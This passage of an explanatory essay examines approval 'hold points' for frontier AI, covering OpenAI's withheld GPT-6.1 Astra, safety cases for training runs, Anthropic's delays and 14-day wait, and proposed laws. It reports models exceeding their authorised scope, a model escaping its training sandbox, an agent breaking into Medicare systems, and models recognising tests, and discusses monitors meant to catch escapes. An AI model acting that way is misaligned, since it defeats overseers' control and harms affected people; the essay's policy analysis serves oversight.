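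GPT-5.6 is the only one of the three cases in which an outside authority, the government, is known to have asked for the restriction. This was a request, not an order, so the restriction still required OpenAI's agreement.

### OpenAI's reviews and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported in September that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was an explicit decision to withhold a product, based on evidence about the model.

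OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which a model begins in sealed research environments, then moves to practical work by employees, then to outside users. If OpenAI follows this process, a model stays at its current stage until safety reviewers have assessed whether all its protections together are sufficient for its capabilities and access.

The bodies that check OpenAI's decisions have weaker authority than nuclear or drug regulators. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but both belong to the organisation that gains from a release. Ontario Power Generation and drug companies do not appoint the officials who decide whether they may proceed.

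Containing a model also limits what its developer can learn about it. Training frontier models without internet access makes OpenAI's research stage much safer, but it yields little evidence about how they would behave online. OpenAI can get some of this evidence from employees' use if it gives them the same tools as customers and waits long enough before the public release.

### Safety cases before training continues

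Most AI approval stages come before deployment, but the most serious incidents of 2026 happened earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a system as well as deploying it.

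For a training run, the main claim might be that the model cannot do serious harm outside its sandbox. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the sandbox has no route to the internet and that monitors would catch an escape in time to stop it. Each claim would need evidence, such as the results of attacks on the sandbox. If the model got out, a reviewer could see which claim had failed.

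The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the proposed practices. Developers would measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block further work. They would keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and urgent alerts would automatically pause a run. The guidelines do not cover deployment inside or outside the company.

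OpenAI had already tried something similar in August. While its largest training run was on hold, it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also expanded its monitoring, which added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The smaller runs were an informative earlier stage, at least for problems that do not depend on scale. OpenAI lifted the hold on 28 August, but a different model escaped its sandbox during training on 20 September, so the evidence had not established that OpenAI's training was secure in general.

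A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, a year after engineers had completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft. An AI company that writes and judges its own safety cases could make the same mistake. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says AI is too unpredictable for them to be as rigorous yet as those in aviation or nuclear power. This makes independent review more important.

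### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei argued that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies had to slow down enough to manage the danger. He announced several measures that Anthropic would take alone.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic could extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. The company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because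 leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic postponed the general release of some new models until it improved the programs that detect misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that these programs were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its controls.

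Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei also wants the law to require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

Only some of these measures are hold points.

| Measure | Who decides | Evidence required | What happens by default |
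|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic | Safety and security progress that satisfies the company | The delay continues |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | None | Research use begins after 14 days |
| Proposed legal wait | An agency could extend it | None | Research use begins when the wait ends |
| Proposed capability thresholds | An agency | Safety gains that match the model's capability | Training or deployment stays blocked |

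A waiting period ends on a set date regardless of what evaluators have learned, but it is useful if they use the time well. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen reports that METR had only six days with OpenAI's o1-preview before testing ended in September 2024. A two-week waiting period would be an improvement.

However, 14 days looks too short by the rule from TGN1412. OpenAI may have taken as long as 55 days to discover its agent's break-in at Medicare. In that case, a 14-day wait would have ended long before the discovery, a 60-day wait would have left only five days to respond, and a 90-day wait would have left five weeks. This is one case, and better monitoring should make discovery faster. But if a new model introduced a flaw into its successor, people might not notice until after they had trained the successor. No wait before the research began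 could reveal such a flaw, so developers would need another hold point before they used the successor.

The mathematician Häggström (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a 14-day wait gains almost no time. Even if progress stopped during the waits, six generations of models would add 84 days before AI escaped human control. The real delay would probably be shorter, because Anthropic can keep using its previous model. If the new model made research 20 per cent faster, each 14-day wait would set Anthropic back only 2.3 days, and six would set it back 14. A 90-day wait would set it back 15 days per generation. Waits of this length therefore do little to slow AI unless each model is much better at research than the one before, and they are mainly useful for testing.

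Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei replies that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Even if he is right, this is an argument against stopping for long, and it does not explain why 14 days is the right length.

Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic about the dates. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original plan for November, and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research during the 14 days. The blog still concludes that the delay was real, because Anthropic had mentioned it in its share prospectus in October, where a false statement carries legal risk. Evaluators from METR and other organisations now work inside Anthropic and could check both measures if the company let them see which projects used the new model.

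### What the proposed law would change

Amodei concedes that companies should not regulate themselves. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that under his plan, government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, his earlier essay suggested requiring evidence of particular safety properties before a model at a defined capability threshold could advance, which would make the threshold a true hold point.

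If regulators have only the power to block a model, it goes ahead when they are slow, short of staff or unsure. Tech Trenches reports that a draft bill Anthropic had promoted to Congress in October would have given them less power than that. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The government would have had to prove a model dangerous, instead of the developer having to prove it safe, as drug companies must for their products. Amodei's essay comes closer to the approach used for drugs, but proposes no values for the thresholds.

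The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits but asks who would perform them and what would happen after a bad result. He expects that a reluctant company could write a risk report that met the rules but revealed little. A partial remedy would be to let a regulator choose the tests and keep the model on hold until the regulator has the results.

### Whether stages are just more small steps

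Adding stages could make the original problem worse. If a model passes five hold points, and the authority at each accepts a further 1 per cent chance of disaster, the total risk is about 4.9 per cent. People also become more committed as they spend more.

Drug regulators avoid the first difficulty by using all the evidence so far to judge whether a drug's benefits justify its harms. They would not approve it merely because phase 3 looked much like phase 2. An AI hold point needs a similar review of the whole system. For example, before the office assistant could make payments, the firm would review everything it could then do, including reading mail from strangers. Commitment is harder to remove, but about 42 per cent of drugs fail in phase 3, which shows that late refusals can be common when someone else controls the decision or when the company knows it will have to convince a regulator.

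OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic's delay, show that AI companies do make clear decisions, but both of these decisions were about new models. GPT-6 Astra remained in use, and its customers could keep connecting it to more of their work. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the delay. Training and release are events that everyone recognises, whereas a user who turns off approval requests, or a company whose agents take over a little more research each week, may never reach a point where anyone has to ask permission.

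Companies could set hold points for those changes too, for example before letting an agent spend money without approval. Some thresholds are hard to measure. Anthropic, for instance, has promised extra safeguards by the time its pace of progress doubles. It could start a hold as soon as it can no longer rule out that it has reached that threshold, which is how it handled the stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.
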